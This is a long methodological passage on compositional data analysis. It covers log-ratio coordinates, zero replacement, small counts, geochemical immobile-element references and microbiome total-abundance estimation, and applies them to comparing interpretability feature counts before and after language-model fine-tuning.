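The case for isometric coordinates is geometric. Coenders and colleagues describe a shift that began around 2001, when researchers started to treat log-ratios as coordinates in a space with its own distances and angles, rather than just a way to transform data. On this view, choosing a different set of balances rotates the axes but leaves the distances between points unchanged. Pairwise log-ratios mostly give axes that are not at right angles. *Analysing pairwise logratios revisited* argues that these oblique axes cause conceptual and practical problems, and proposes building a separate right-angled system around each pairwise log-ratio so that analysts can keep the simple ratios.

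The choice among thousands of possible balances is less arbitrary when the parts already belong to a hierarchy. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* gives a method for building coordinates from any tree, including trees with branches that split more than two ways. Boughorbel and colleagues' taxonomy is such a tree, with seven classes at the top and thirty categories below. The method would produce 6 coordinates for differences between classes and 23 for differences within them. The choice is still partly arbitrary because the coordinates at each branch depend on the order in which the analyst lists its children.

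Greenacre and colleagues reply that exact isometry was never one of Aitchison's requirements and that researchers give up too much to get it. A geochemist or doctor can understand what a pairwise log-ratio means, which is often not true of a balance. They also show that the inexact alternative can give nearly the same results. In the soil survey, they compared 52 elements as possible denominators and chose aluminium. The resulting map of the samples had a correlation of 0.990 with the exact one, and when they sorted 6,799 samples into three clusters, the two methods agreed on 99 per cent of them.

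This is strong evidence for that data set, but it may not carry over to a table of seven feature classes. A good denominator should vary little from sample to sample, and 52 elements include far more candidates than seven classes do.

Aitchison wrote that "compositional data analysis is simple", and in a 2008 lecture he called the insistence on isometric coordinates a "pure-mathematical trap". He imagined a urologist who has measured four constituents of patients' kidney stones and wants to know which patients will form another stone. A consultant tells the urologist to calculate three quantities. One is the sum of the logarithms of the first three constituents minus three times the logarithm of the fourth, all divided by the square root of 12. The urologist would reasonably ask why this quantity and not another, and isometry has little to do with the answer.

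The dispute matters less for regression, because any complete set of log-ratios gives the same predictions when a composition is used to predict something else. Only the coefficients differ. Both camps accept this. *Accounting statement analysis at industry level* (2023) recommends pairwise log-ratios for statistical models but warns that results based on distances, such as clusters, depend on which pairs the analyst picked. Some researchers from the coordinates tradition have also moved towards simple ratios. For example, Nesrstová, Wilms and colleagues (2024) look for the few pairs that matter most in *Identifying Important Pairwise Logratios in Compositional Data with Sparse Principal Component Analysis*.

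A few pairwise log-ratios, chosen in advance and reported with their counts, are enough to compare one breakdown before training with one after. This comparison involves no clustering or PCA, so it hardly matters whether the transform preserves distances. Distances start to matter with dozens of checkpoints or layers, and the centered log-ratio (clr) gives them exactly, with no balances to interpret.

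Greenacre has since questioned whether log-ratios are always necessary. A method can be approximately coherent, just as it can be approximately isometric, and *The chiPower transformation* (2022) measures how close a method comes to coherence. For the nine rare earth elements in the soil data, taking square roots of the shares and then standardising them came very close, with a correlation of 0.998 between the results from the full and reduced tables. Coenders and colleagues object that such alternatives conflict with the basic principles of compositional analysis.

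Greenacre and Erb (2026), in *The statistical analysis of complete compositional data*, add that coherence is irrelevant when a composition is complete, meaning that it includes every possible part. Their main example is how 980 people in Britain spent a day. The hours always add up to 24, nobody can add a further activity, and more time at work means less time for something else. They argue that researchers can analyse the hours directly in such cases.

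Their results only sometimes favour plain units. When they predicted self-rated health from time use among 652 people under 60, the log-ratio model fitted somewhat better (an AIC of 1727.5 against 1742.1, where lower is better). When they predicted a fish's habitat from its stomach contents, plain proportions did better (38.4 against 45.7). The choice of model also affects the size of the estimated difference. Moving an hour from sleep to work went with a rise of 0.065 on the four-point health scale in the plain model and 0.034 in the log-ratio model.

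Greenacre and Erb consider log-ratios necessary whenever the size behind the shares is relevant and ambiguous. This clearly applies to the SimPO lists, even though a breakdown that sorts every feature on a list might look complete in this sense, because nobody knows how much of the drop from 112 features to 89 is due to training. A dictionary of fixed width looks more like the 24-hour day, because its category counts also add up to a constant. But researchers choose the width of a dictionary, unlike the length of a day, so a trade-off between its categories need not be a trade-off in the model.

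## Zeros, small counts and the choice of categories

A log-ratio is undefined if either of its two categories has no features. As Coenders and colleagues put it, a zero is not relative to anything. Feature lists often have empty categories. In Chopra's four lists for layer 22, 7 of the 28 category counts are zero. A category that training created would also have been empty before training.

### Why a category can be empty

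How to handle a zero depends on its cause. *A field guide for the compositional analysis of any-omics data* (Quinn, Erb and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of zero.

An essential zero is a true absence. For example, a text-only model has no features that fire on images, because it never receives any. A rounding zero means something is present but falls below a detection threshold. The direct comparison of the SimPO and instruction-tuned models may have produced a rounding zero, since a looser cut-off would have counted some features as exclusive.

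A count zero arises because the list is too short to include a rare category. Chopra's ten-feature list for safety training has no safety features, which could be an example. If safety features appeared at the same rate as on the tool-calling list (5 in 50), a ten-feature list would contain none about a third of the time.

It is impossible to tell from the number alone which kind of zero it is. *Statistics or biology*, on gene activity in single cells, concludes that biological zeros can hardly be told apart from the others without outside knowledge. A count zero does become unlikely when the expected count is large enough. *MSPminer*, a method for grouping bacterial genes, relies on this: if a count follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent random events) with an average of 6, it will be zero only 0.2 per cent of the time. If one feature in ten is a safety feature,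 a list would need about 60 features for a zero to be that unlikely.

### Filling in a zero

The simplest remedy is to replace the zero with a small positive number. Adding 0.5 to every count would do this, but it would also change the ratio of 8 features to 2 from 4 to 3.4. Multiplicative replacement preserves the ratios between nonempty categories because it fills in only the empty ones and shrinks all the others by the same factor, which keeps the total unchanged. Tang, Nordhausen and colleagues (2026), in *A critical comparison of handling zeros in high-dimensional compositional count data*, give 65 per cent of the detection limit as a common choice for the inserted value. For a list of features, where the smallest nonzero count is 1, that would be 0.65.

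Bayesian replacement derives the value from an assumption about the shares before any counting, called a prior. If the prior gives each of $D$ categories the weight of $a$ imaginary features, the estimated share of category $i$ is

$$\frac{n_i + a}{N + aD}$$

An empty category gets a share of $a/(N + aD)$, and the other shares shrink in proportion, as before. Standard values for $a$ include 1 (the Bayes-Laplace prior), 1/2 (Jeffreys) and $1/D$ (Perks).

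The choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose two lists each have 100 features in seven categories. Deception features go from 0 to 3, and code features stay at 20. The growth of deception relative to code is then:

| Method | Value inserted for 0 | Growth relative to code |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with 1 | 1 | 3.0-fold |
| Bayes-Laplace prior | 0.93 | 3.2-fold |
| Replace with 0.65 | 0.65 | 4.6-fold |
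| Jeffreys prior | 0.48 | 6.2-fold |
| Perks prior | 0.14 | 21-fold |
| Replace with 0.01 | 0.01 | 300-fold |

All six rows describe the same three features. The count increased, but the size of the ratio comes almost entirely from the inserted value. With the Perks prior, the ratio also depends on how finely the researcher divided the other categories. Using thirty categories instead of seven would turn the 21-fold increase into a 91-fold one.

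Drawing many values instead of inserting one shows the uncertainty. The program ALDEx2, which biologists use to compare groups of samples, adds 0.5 to each count and draws sets of shares from a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of shares that sum to one. Quinn and colleagues used 128 draws and repeated the analysis on each. No drawn share is exactly zero, and the shares of nearly empty categories vary widely between draws. For the deception features, the median growth relative to code is about 14-fold, and 95 per cent of draws would fall between 0.8-fold and about 6,800-fold. These figures depend on the prior, and adding 1 instead of 0.5 lowers the median to about 5-fold and the upper end to about 165-fold. Both ranges are too wide to justify reporting a precise multiple.

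Tang and colleagues tested eleven methods of replacing zeros on counts of 3,937 microbial genes in 89 rabbit samples. The original table had no zeros, so they could turn small values into zeros and check how well each method restored them. No method was best throughout. The most dependable one used patterns shared across samples, which aren't available when comparing two feature lists. The Bayesian method and replacement with 1 did comparatively badly, but the test put them at a disadvantage because it removed every value below a threshold for each gene, and some of those values were far larger than 1.

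No replacement value suits an essential zero, because there is no hidden amount to estimate. Coenders and colleagues say that no general method exists for handling such zeros, and suggest merging categories where that makes sense or analysing the samples with and without the zero separately. Quinn and colleagues would allow the analyst to drop the category, but ask for evidence that the handling of zeros does not change the conclusion. In the deception example, the conclusion that the second list has more deception features passes that test, but a claim about how many times more it has does not.

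With only two lists, it is better to report "none of 100 before, three of 100 after" than a ratio. If three features were assigned at random to the two lists, all three would land in the "after" list about one time in eight.

### Powers instead of logarithms

Power transformations need no replacement at all. The Box-Cox transformation turns a share $p$ into

$$\frac{p^{\alpha} - 1}{\alpha}$$

which approaches $\log p$ as $\alpha$ approaches zero, but has a finite value at $p = 0$ for any positive $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, which amounts to taking square roots, a rise from 0 to 3 per cent is a change of 0.35. A category that started at 20 per cent would have to reach 38.5 per cent to change by as much, so the method still gives small shares a lot of weight, but not an unlimited amount.

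In the Northern Irish soil survey, where 1.1 per cent of the values were zeros, Greenacre and colleagues found that square roots of the original data came closest to the log-ratio results, with a correlation of 0.961. Smaller powers are nearer to the logarithm, but they agreed less well because the zeros began to distort the results. A drawback of using powers is that the results depend on which other categories are in the table and on the power $\alpha$. Researchers usually choose $\alpha$ by checking which value fits or predicts best across many samples, and two feature lists are too few for that.

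### Small counts

A count of 1 or 2 is hardly more informative than a zero, even though it causes no error message. *Ensuring That Fundamentals of Quantitative Microbiology Are Reflected in Microbial Diversity Analyses* criticizes the double standard of treating zeros as mistakes and counts of two as infallible.

Logarithms measure proportional change, so they magnify changes in small counts. One extra feature raises the log of a count by 0.69 if the category had one feature, by 0.41 if it had two, and by only 0.03 if it had 32. But a small category can gain or lose one feature by chance as easily as a large one can. The largest log changes in a table therefore tend to be in its rarest categories, even if training affected every category equally.

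Shares hide the uncertainty that small counts would reveal. Lovell, Chua and McGrath (2020), in *Counts*, point out that (1, 2, 3) and (100, 200, 300) are the same composition. The second category is twice the size of the first in both. If each count behaves like an independent random count, the 95 per cent interval for that ratio is 0.18 to 22 with the small counts and 1.6 to 2.5 with the large ones.

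Counts also change only by whole numbers. Lovell and colleagues took 100 pairs of counts, averaging about 500 and 250, divided them by 100 and rounded to whole numbers, which left only nine different pairs. The instruction-tuned list has four hallucination-detection features, so the smallest fall it can show is 25 per cent. If training weakened a category by 10 per cent, a count of four would either stay the same or overstate the change.

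Weighting each category by its average share limits the influence of rare ones. Greenacre and colleagues suggest this for data in which rare parts vary excessively. For the SimPO and instruction-tuned lists, weighting cuts the contribution of linguistic capabilities and error handling from 63 to 36 per cent of the squared distance, while safety and specialised capabilities, the two largest classes, account for 56 per cent. The small counts no longer dominate the result, but they are still as imprecise as before.

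### Adding categories or averaging them

Merging small categories gives larger counts and fewer zeros. There are two ways to do it, and they can disagree about what happened. The format class in the SimPO study is a good example, because it is the only one of the seven classes for which the published figures reveal every category. The counts for JSON and API integration come from subtracting the other two categories from the class total:

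| Category | Instruction-tuned | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Structured output generation | 8 | 4 |
| Template following | 2 | 4 |
| JSON and API integration | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 12 | 10 |
| Product | 32 | 32 |
| Geometric mean | 3.17 | 3.17 |

The total number of features in the class fell by a sixth. But a balance combines categories using their geometric mean, which did not change because the halving of one category cancelled the doubling of another.

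*Amalgamations in a hierarchy as a way of variable selection* (Greenacre and Graeve, 2025) treats addition as the obvious way to combine categories. Biochemists already add up fatty acids into saturated, monounsaturated and polyunsaturated groups. Graeve, a biochemist, divided 40 fatty acids from small Arctic crustaceans into such groups and subgroups, and seven log-ratios between the sums accounted for 63.1 per cent of the variation in all the log-ratios. *GeoCoDA* argues that ratios of sums deserve the name "balance" more than ratios of geometric means do.

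The format class also shows how strongly small categories affect a balance. If one of the two JSON features on the SimPO list had been assigned to another class, the sum would fall by 10 per cent, from 10 to 9, but the geometric mean would fall by 21 per cent. If both had been assigned elsewhere, the geometric mean would be zero.

The case against adding categories together rests on consistency. Greenacre and Graeve quote a 2015 textbook in which Pawlowsky-Glahn and colleagues call addition "incompatible" with the book's techniques, because the log of a sum is not a sum of logs. Suppose a class contains three categories, and training doubles the template-following features and changes nothing else. The log of the geometric mean rises by 0.23 whatever the starting counts. The log of the sum rises by 0.15 if the counts start at 8, 2 and 2, with template-following at 2, but by 0.34 if they start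 at 4, 4 and 2, with template-following at 4. The same proportional change has different effects on the sum in different models, which complicates any analysis that averages log-ratios or measures distances between compositions. Adding also discards information about the original categories, as Tang and colleagues note, although a single geometric mean does that too.

For feature breakdowns, the case for adding counts is stronger than the case for taking their geometric mean. The sum is the number of features on the list that concern format, which people want to know, and it doesn't depend on how finely the class is divided. Suppose the labelling model had split structured output into lists and tables, with four features each before SimPO training and two each after. The sums would still be 12 and 10, but the geometric mean would fall by 16 per cent instead of staying the same. A method that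 depends on the number of subcategories is hard to defend when a language model generated them. Geometric means make more sense when each subcategory is meaningful in itself and the question is their average proportional change.

### Fixing the categories first

Combining categories still requires deciding which ones belong together. Template following could reasonably move from the format class to user interaction, which already includes instruction following, a category with a very similar definition. The move would reverse the direction of both classes' results without relabelling any features. The format class would fall from 10 features to 6 after training, and its share would fall by 24.5% instead of rising by the published 4.9%. User interaction would fall from 18 features to 15, and its share would rise by 4.9% instead of falling by the published 13.5%.

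A researcher who sees the results first can choose the grouping that makes the better story, perhaps without meaning to. To avoid this, researchers can fix the categories, and the classes they belong to, before comparing the models. They could take the categories from an earlier study, or pool the features from both lists and group them without knowing which model each came from. Boughorbel and colleagues first tried standard linguistic categories, found them too narrow, and then had Claude 3 Opus develop new ones. They describe the final taxonomy as the one acquired for SimPO features. Categories built around one list may fit the other less well. The only feature outside the seven classes is on the instruction-tuned list, which is consistent with this, but a single feature is weak evidence.

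Researchers should also publish the counts at the finest level, including the zeros, so that readers can group the categories themselves. Readers who see only that format features fell from 12 to 10 can't tell that structured output halved while template following doubled. Boughorbel and colleagues list ten of their thirty categories, so readers can't check from the published tables whether a different grouping would change the result for the other six classes.

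## How geochemists measure gains and losses against an unchanged element

A log-ratio shows how one category changed relative to another. If the category in the denominator stayed the same, the whole change came from the numerator, and the ratio measures real growth or loss. Geochemists work out what a rock has gained or lost by comparing every other element with one they believe did not move in or out of the rock, which they call immobile. Titanium and zirconium are common choices because they tend to sit in minerals that water barely dissolves. Microbiome researchers use the same idea and call it reference frames.

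Rock analyses come as percentages, the kind of data whose constant sum troubled Chayes. Suppose a rock weighs 100 grams and water dissolves 50 grams of its silica:

| | Before | After | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silica | 70 g | 20 g | 70% | 40% |
| Titanium oxide | 1 g | 1 g | 1% | 2% |
| Everything else | 29 g | 29 g | 29% | 58% |
| Total | 100 g | 50 g | 100% | 100% |

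"Everything else" doubles its share, though nothing was added.

### From volumes to a fixed element

Gresens (1967), in *Composition-volume relationships of metasomatism*, tackled this for rocks that fluids alter by carrying material in or out while the rock stays solid. Let $C_j$ and $C_j'$ be the percentages of component $j$ before and after, $\rho$ and $\rho'$ the densities of the rock, and $f_V$ its final volume divided by its original volume. The gain or loss of the component, in grams per 100 grams of original rock, is then

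$$\Delta_j = f_V\,\frac{\rho'}{\rho}\,C_j' - C_j$$

The factor in front of $C_j'$ is the final mass divided by the original mass, so it corresponds to the missing $N'/N$. A laboratory can measure the percentages and densities, but it can't measure $f_V$ directly because the original rock no longer exists, so $f_V$ has to be obtained another way.

One option is to assume that the volume stayed the same. If the silica left pores behind, the density of the example rock halved, and the formula correctly gives $0.5 \times 58 - 29 = 0$ for everything else. But if the rock collapsed as the silica left, its volume halved and its density hardly changed. Assuming constant volume would then give a false gain of $58 - 29 = 29$ grams. Khalaf (1999), in *Composition-Volume Changes during Metasomatic Alteration of Pan African Andesitic Volcanic Rocks*, points out that the case for constant volume is usually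 based on well-preserved textures, and that volume changes are hard to judge in fine-grained rock. For the older of two lava sequences in Egypt's Eastern Desert, Khalaf calculated volume changes from a 25 per cent loss to a 25 per cent gain.

With an immobile element, geochemists don't need to know how the volume changed. The element's $\Delta$ is zero, so the unknown factor equals its percentage before divided by its percentage after. For titanium oxide this is 1/2, which is the correct ratio of the total mass after to the total mass before.

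In 1986 the geologist J. A. Grant turned this into a graph, the isocon diagram, which plots each component's percentage after alteration against its percentage before. As Grant (2005) explains in *Isocon analysis*, the immobile components define a straight line through the origin, the isocon. Its slope is the original mass divided by the final mass, which is 2 for the example rock. Titanium oxide, at (1, 2), and everything else except silica, at (29, 58), lie on the line. Components above the line were gained, and components below it were lost. Silica is at (70, 40), far below the line's height of 140 at that point, because some of it dissolved.

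The mass-transfer coefficient, which Brimhall and Dietrich introduced in 1987, puts the same comparison into one number per component:

$$\tau_j = \frac{C_j'/C_{\text{ref}}'}{C_j/C_{\text{ref}}} - 1$$

*Ediacaran-Cambrian paleosols of Nevada and California* uses τ to tell ancient soils from ordinary sediment, and describes the method as a reformulation of older equations for the alteration of ores. If the reference was immobile, τ is the fraction of a component's original amount that was gained or lost. A value of −1 means the component is completely gone, and +1 means it doubled. For silica, τ is $(40/2)/(70/1) - 1 = -0.71$, which matches the loss of 50 of the original 70 grams. For everything else, τ is $(58/2)/(29/1) - 1 = 0$.

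The quantity $\log(1 + \tau_j)$ is the change in component $j$'s additive log-ratio, with the reference as denominator. Treating this relative change as an absolute one requires assuming that the amount of titanium stayed the same.

### Testing a reference

A single reference can't be checked against itself, because its own τ is always zero. In *geochemically open geological processes*, geologists in Chile and Canada demonstrated the problem with hypothetical rocks. They started with 100 grams of a 16-component rock and added or removed material to make seven altered versions. Only titanium oxide and zirconium kept the same mass in all seven, but even their concentrations changed in every version.

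With titanium oxide as the reference, τ for zirconium was zero, and with zirconium as the reference, τ for titanium oxide was zero. Both references gave the same τ for each of the other components. When the geologists used aluminium oxide, strontium or phosphorus oxide instead, nothing else appeared immobile and every calculated gain and loss was wrong. They conclude that at least two immobile elements are needed to confirm that either one is immobile.

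Their method, Isomass, also scores each candidate by summing the squares of all the τ values it produces. A low score means that the other components appear to have changed little. When they reanalysed three published data sets, their results did not always match the original choices. For a soil on Hainan Island, earlier researchers had favoured niobium as the most stable element, but Isomass selected titanium and hafnium. For a lava flow in Ontario, it selected aluminium and vanadium instead of thorium.

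Agreement between two candidates is still weaker evidence than it looks. Duan and Liu (2024), in *The essence of Isocon line and principle for selection of immobile components*, show that any components whose amounts changed by the same factor lie on a common line through the origin. The example rock would have ended up with the same percentages if it had lost 30 grams of silica while its titanium oxide and everything else doubled. It would still weigh 100 grams, with 40 of silica, 2 of titanium oxide and 58 of everything else, and the isocon diagram would be identical.

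Geochemists have to use chemistry to choose between the two histories. A fluid that exactly doubled dozens of substances would be implausible, whereas water commonly dissolves silica. Duan and Liu recommend choosing the components with the strongest tendency to stay in the rock rather than enter the fluid, and checking that the candidates stay together in all the samples, not only in those that fit. Grant likewise advises considering the chemistry of the element and of the process, even when the line looks good.

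Some researchers average several reference elements so that an error in one has less effect. *Distribution, mobility and exposure risk of rare earth elements, uranium and thorium* compares Amazonian soils with the waste from illegal tin mining, and uses the geometric mean of niobium and tantalum as its reference. Hafnium would have been a poor reference because it occurs in zircon, a dense mineral that can build up in the waste. Extra hafnium in the denominator would make other elements' gains look smaller than they were.

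### When the reference moved

If the true fractional change in the reference is $r$, the calculated values follow

$$1 + \tau_j^{\text{calculated}} = \frac{1 + \tau_j^{\text{true}}}{1 + r}$$

Suppose the example rock also lost a fifth of its titanium oxide, so $r = -0.2$. Everything else would then get a τ of $1/0.8 - 1 = 0.25$, a false gain of about 7 grams. The calculated loss of silica would be 45 grams instead of 50. The error scales every component by the same factor, so their order is still right, but the dividing line between gains and losses is wrong.

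Derry, Grant and colleagues (2021), in *Refractory element and Ti isotope constraints on parent material variability*, analysed 93 samples of weathered material from Kohala, a volcano in Hawaii. The ratio of niobium to tantalum was constant at 17.0 ± 0.3, close to its value in fresh lava, but the ratio of zirconium to niobium went well outside the range for fresh lava as the soils became more acidic. Because zirconium had moved, using it as the reference would have understated the losses of other elements.

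The pattern was reversed around five sulphide ore bodies, where zirconium and titanium mostly stayed put while niobium could be extremely mobile, as Finlow-Bates and Stumpfl found in *The Behaviour of So-Called Immobile Elements in Hydrothermally Altered Rocks*. Niobium, a good reference for weathering in Hawaii, was therefore a bad one there. Even zirconium can be highly mobile in hot fluids, most often those rich in fluorine, according to Rubin and colleagues (1993) in *The Mobility of Zirconium and Other Immobile Elements during Hydrothermal Alteration*. *Hydrothermal mobility of Ti, Zr and REE* (1990) reports that titanium and zirconium migrated together in the same fluid in marbles beside two bodies of once-molten rock in the Alps. An element is therefore immobile only with respect to a particular process, and two standard references can both fail in the same place.

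### Looking for a titanium among features

The SimPO table shows how easily this could go wrong with features. Suppose a researcher had only the percentages for the seven classes and looked for two whose shares changed by a similar factor. The share of information processing rose by a factor of 1.06 and that of format control by 1.05, so they lie almost on the same line in an isocon diagram. They also have the lowest Isomass scores, 0.38 each, with safety next at 0.57. With either class as the reference, τ for safety is about +0.26, which would mean about a quarter more safety features.

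In the reconstructed counts, safety gained only one feature, while information processing and format control each lost about a sixth of theirs. The latter two classes agreed because they shrank together, as Duan and Liu warn, and one close match is not surprising among so many possible pairs. The Isomass score made the problem worse by favouring classes near the middle of the range, which makes sense only if most classes hardly changed.

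A better approach is to choose a category unrelated to the training. For a model fine-tuned on English maths problems, this might be features for Korean text or plant names. Training on a broad range of prompts leaves few such categories. After SimPO training, for example, the model's answers received higher ratings in Chinese, German and English.

Narrow training leaves more candidates for an unchanged reference category, but it can still alter categories unrelated to the task. Every feature depends on the same weights, and under superposition the directions overlap, so an update that helps with maths can also shift unrelated directions. In Chopra's late-layer list of features disturbed by maths training, code features were the most common kind. Geochemists can usually explain why titanium stays in a rock by which minerals hold it and how easily those minerals dissolve, but no comparable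 theory predicts which features fine-tuning will leave unchanged.

A researcher could partly make up for that by fine-tuning copies of one model on several unrelated tasks and looking for categories whose ratios to each other stay the same in every copy. This would be the equivalent of Duan and Liu's rule that candidates should agree in all samples. The test would detect categories that respond differently to different tasks, but it would miss a set of categories that every kind of fine-tuning shrinks by the same factor.

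Geologists often have to guess what the original rock was like. On Kohala, weathering hardly moved titanium or niobium, but the ratio of titanium oxide to niobium still varied more than tenfold because the lavas differed. Comparing a soil with the wrong lava could therefore produce a large false gain or loss. Interpretability researchers can avoid this source of error by comparing the trained model with a saved copy from before training.

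Another possible reference is a set of features matched one to one between the two models, for instance because their directions are nearly the same. Each matched pair adds one feature to each side by definition, so the number of matched features can't change, which makes this reference circular for counts. But with good matches, a researcher wouldn't need τ and could count how many safety features persisted, disappeared or appeared. Doing this for the SimPO lists would show whether the one extra safety feature reflects a single addition or, say, eight losses and nine additions.

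Matched features are more useful as a reference for activity. Fine-tuning can make a model's activation vectors longer overall, which would make many features fire more strongly. If matched features fire 10 per cent more strongly on the same text and safety features fire 15 per cent more strongly, the activity of safety features has grown by $1.15/1.10 - 1$, or about 4.5 per cent, relative to the matched set.

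That figure is accurate only if the matched features represent their patterns as strongly as before, and matching by direction does not show that they do. Training could make a feature fire less strongly without changing its direction. In a TopK dictionary, a matched feature can also stop firing because other features now score higher. If one dictionary uses two features for a pattern that the other represents with one, those features cannot be matched one to one.

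Small counts are another difficulty. One gram of titanium oxide contains more than $10^{21}$ titanium atoms, so chance variation in their number is negligible, but a reference category might contain only seven features. If feature counts vary like independent random counts, the reference category would need about 770 features in each model for its own noise to contribute less than roughly 10 per cent to τ at the 95 per cent level. That is possible in a full dictionary, but not in a list of about a hundred features.

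## How microbiome researchers measure or bound the total

Microbiome researchers want to know which bacteria in a gut or a mouth became more or less numerous, for instance after a course of antibiotics. Their instruments measure each species' share of the total, and they rarely have a species whose abundance they can assume stayed constant, as geochemists often assume for titanium. So some researchers measure the total, some make only claims that don't depend on it, and some work with a range of possible totals.

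DNA sequencing doesn't preserve the total number of bacteria in a sample. A laboratory extracts DNA from the sample, copies part of it and loads some of the copies into a sequencer, which returns short sequences called reads. Software then matches each read to a kind of bacterium. Gloor and colleagues extend their example of tigers and ladybugs by giving the area a fixed number of slots for animals. Once every slot is full, a new ladybug has to displace another animal. A sequencer's capacity is also limited, so doubling the amount of DNA doesn't double the reads, as Quinn and colleagues note. The number of reads does vary between samples, but mostly for technical reasons such as uneven loading. More reads make the estimated shares more precise, but they don't show how many bacteria the sample contained.

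*Beyond Normalization* (Nixon, Gloor and Silverman, 2024) gives an example in which both read counts and shares can mislead. Before a drug treatment, 2,000 of 3,000 reads come from one kind of bacterium. Afterwards, 5,000 of 10,000 do. Its read count rose and its share fell from 67 to 50 per cent, but the actual number of these bacteria could have risen or fallen. Suppose the community had 18,000 cells before treatment, 12,000 of them of this kind. If the community grew to 45,000 cells, this kind rose to 22,500. If it shrank to 14,000, this kind fell to 7,000.

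### Counting the cells

A flow cytometer counts cells by passing them through a laser beam one at a time. *Individual-network based predictions of microbial interaction signatures for response to biological therapies* describes how a group in Leuven, Belgium, prepares stool for the cytometer. They dissolve 0.2 grams of frozen stool in salt water, dilute it, filter out anything larger than 5 micrometres and add a dye that makes DNA glow. Multiplying the number of cells per gram of stool by a species' share gives the number of cells of that species per gram.

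Doris Vandeputte and colleagues introduced this combination of counting and sequencing in a 2017 paper in *Nature*. One of them recalls in *Count your blessings* that the team rushed to analyse each fresh stool sample within the hour until they found that counts from frozen stool correlated with counts from fresh stool. Cell densities differed by up to ten times between healthy people, and by up to fifty times when the comparison included patients. Two healthy people could therefore have the same share of a species while one had ten times as many of its cells per gram.

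The paper also compared 29 people with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the gut, with 66 healthy people. According to a summary of a talk by Vandeputte in *Methods in Nutrition & Gut Microbiome Research*, the cell counts suggest that the total falls in Crohn's disease, not that the genus *Bacteroides* increases. Its share does rise, but treating that rise as growth is the same mistake as concluding that brushing your teeth makes *Actinomyces* multiply.

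Counting cells takes money and labour, and sequencing studies still typically report only shares (*Use of Fecal Sampling for Assessing Probiotic Effects on the Gut Microbiome*, a 2026 review). In *Fecal microbial load is a major determinant of gut microbiome variation* (2025), Nishijima, Stankevic and colleagues therefore trained a machine-learning model to predict the total from the shares. They had cell counts for 1,894 samples from one group of studies and 1,812 from another. A model trained on either group predicted the totals in the other with a correlation of 0.56, so it accounted for about a third of the variation.

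The model that predicts total bacteria from species' shares relies on regularities in human guts, because shares alone don't determine a total. When stool moves slowly, bacteria have longer to multiply and slow-growing species do better, so a large share of those species usually goes with a large total. Predicting the total number of features in the same way would require many model pairs whose totals were already known.

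Nishijima and colleagues applied their model to 34,539 samples and compared patients with controls for 26 diseases. The predicted total differed between patients and controls for 14 of the diseases. Patients' totals were 17.3 per cent lower on average for nine of these, including Crohn's disease and liver cirrhosis, and 7.7 per cent higher on average for the other five, several of which often involve constipation.

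The researchers then repeated their search for species linked to each disease, including the predicted total in the regression. In the seven diseases where this mattered most, between 23.6 and 75 per cent of the previously significant species were no longer significant. Most of these, such as *Faecalibacterium prausnitzii*, had looked depleted in patients. Most species that were more common in patients stayed significant, including *Fusobacterium nucleatum* in colorectal cancer.

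The predicted total comes from the same shares it is meant to correct, so adjusting for it could remove real effects of disease. Nishijima and colleagues checked this in two diseases for which they also had cell counts. Adjusting for the measured total changed the significance of each species in much the same way as adjusting for the predicted total, with correlations of 0.90 for liver cirrhosis and 0.95 for type 2 diabetes. But even a measured total can't establish the direction of causation. *F. prausnitzii* may protect against inflammation, which speeds up transit through the gut, so losing it could cause the low total rather than result from it.

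### Adding a known amount

Another way to recover the total is to add a known quantity of foreign DNA, called a spike-in, before sequencing. Suppose a laboratory adds 1,000 copies to each of two samples and gets 10,000 reads from each. In the first sample, 100 reads come from the spike-in, so each read represents about 10 copies, and the other 9,900 reads represent about 99,000. In the second, 50 reads come from the spike-in, so each read represents about 20 copies, and the other 9,950 represent about 199,000. The spike-in serves the same purpose as an immobile element, but the researcher knows its amount instead of assuming it stayed the same.

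A spike-in can correct only for what happens after someone adds it. Nixon and colleagues warn that a spike-in added after DNA extraction may show how much DNA was in the tube but not how many microbes were in the gut. Morton and colleagues say the right amount to add is also hard to judge. They also have doubts about quantitative PCR, which estimates the total by copying a gene that all bacteria share, because it copies the gene better for some species than for others.

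Cell counting often gives a concentration rather than a total. In the tooth-brushing experiment, volunteers collected saliva for exactly five minutes so that Morton and colleagues could account for its flow. Laboratories may also get different counts. The average was 1.7 times higher in one of Nishijima and colleagues' two groups than in the other, and they suspect that measurement technique explains part of the gap.

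### Claims that don't need the total

Morton and colleagues argue that researchers can often do without the total if they state what each change is relative to. They call that baseline a reference frame, a term from physics, where a passenger sitting still on a train can be moving relative to the ground. In a log-ratio, the denominator is the reference frame.

In the tooth-brushing data, tests on the shares of individual bacteria disagreed badly with tests on their cell counts. But when Morton and colleagues divided each bacterium's abundance by that of *Actinomyces*, the two sets of tests gave identical results, because the total cancels out of the ratio. *Actinomyces* rose relative to *Haemophilus* (p = 0.00009), a result that holds with or without the cell counts.

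They also used ratios to revisit a study of eczema. The original researchers had found no significant change in the share of *Malassezia*, a genus of yeast, between inflamed and recovered skin. However, the ratio of one species, *M. globosa*, to the bacterium *P. acnes* was significantly higher in inflamed skin, and the same was true in a second set of patients. But the ratio would also rise if *P. acnes* declined and the yeast stayed the same, and neither study measured the total, which could have ruled this out.

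With reference frames, the difficulty therefore becomes choosing the denominator. *Visualizing 'omic feature rankings and log-ratios using Qurro* describes how best to choose one as an open question, and warns that studies can fail to replicate each other just because they used different denominators without reporting them.

### What the standard tests take for granted

Many researchers leave the choice to software. ALDEx2, the program that draws many plausible sets of shares from each sample's counts, converts every draw to centred log-ratios. It then tests each bacterium for a difference between groups and averages the results over the draws. A reader who takes a significant result to mean that a bacterium became more numerous is assuming, as with any centred log-ratio, that the geometric mean of the true amounts did not change. Nixon and colleagues express this as an assumption about the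 total $N$, namely that

$$N = \frac{1}{g(p)}$$

up to a constant, where $g(p)$ is the geometric mean of the shares.

The program ANCOM uses additive log-ratios with a denominator presumed to be unchanged. Its successor, ANCOM-BC (for "bias correction"), accounts for the unknown fraction of bacteria in each sample that end up as reads. Within a sample, this fraction shifts the logarithm of every count by the same amount, which ANCOM-BC estimates from the data and subtracts. This works only if a large group of bacteria stayed the same, because a change shared by nearly all of them looks like a shift in the fraction. Quinn and colleagues describe cells in which this kind of assumption fails. High levels of the protein c-Myc increase production of 90 per cent of the cells' RNA transcripts, with no matching fall in the rest.

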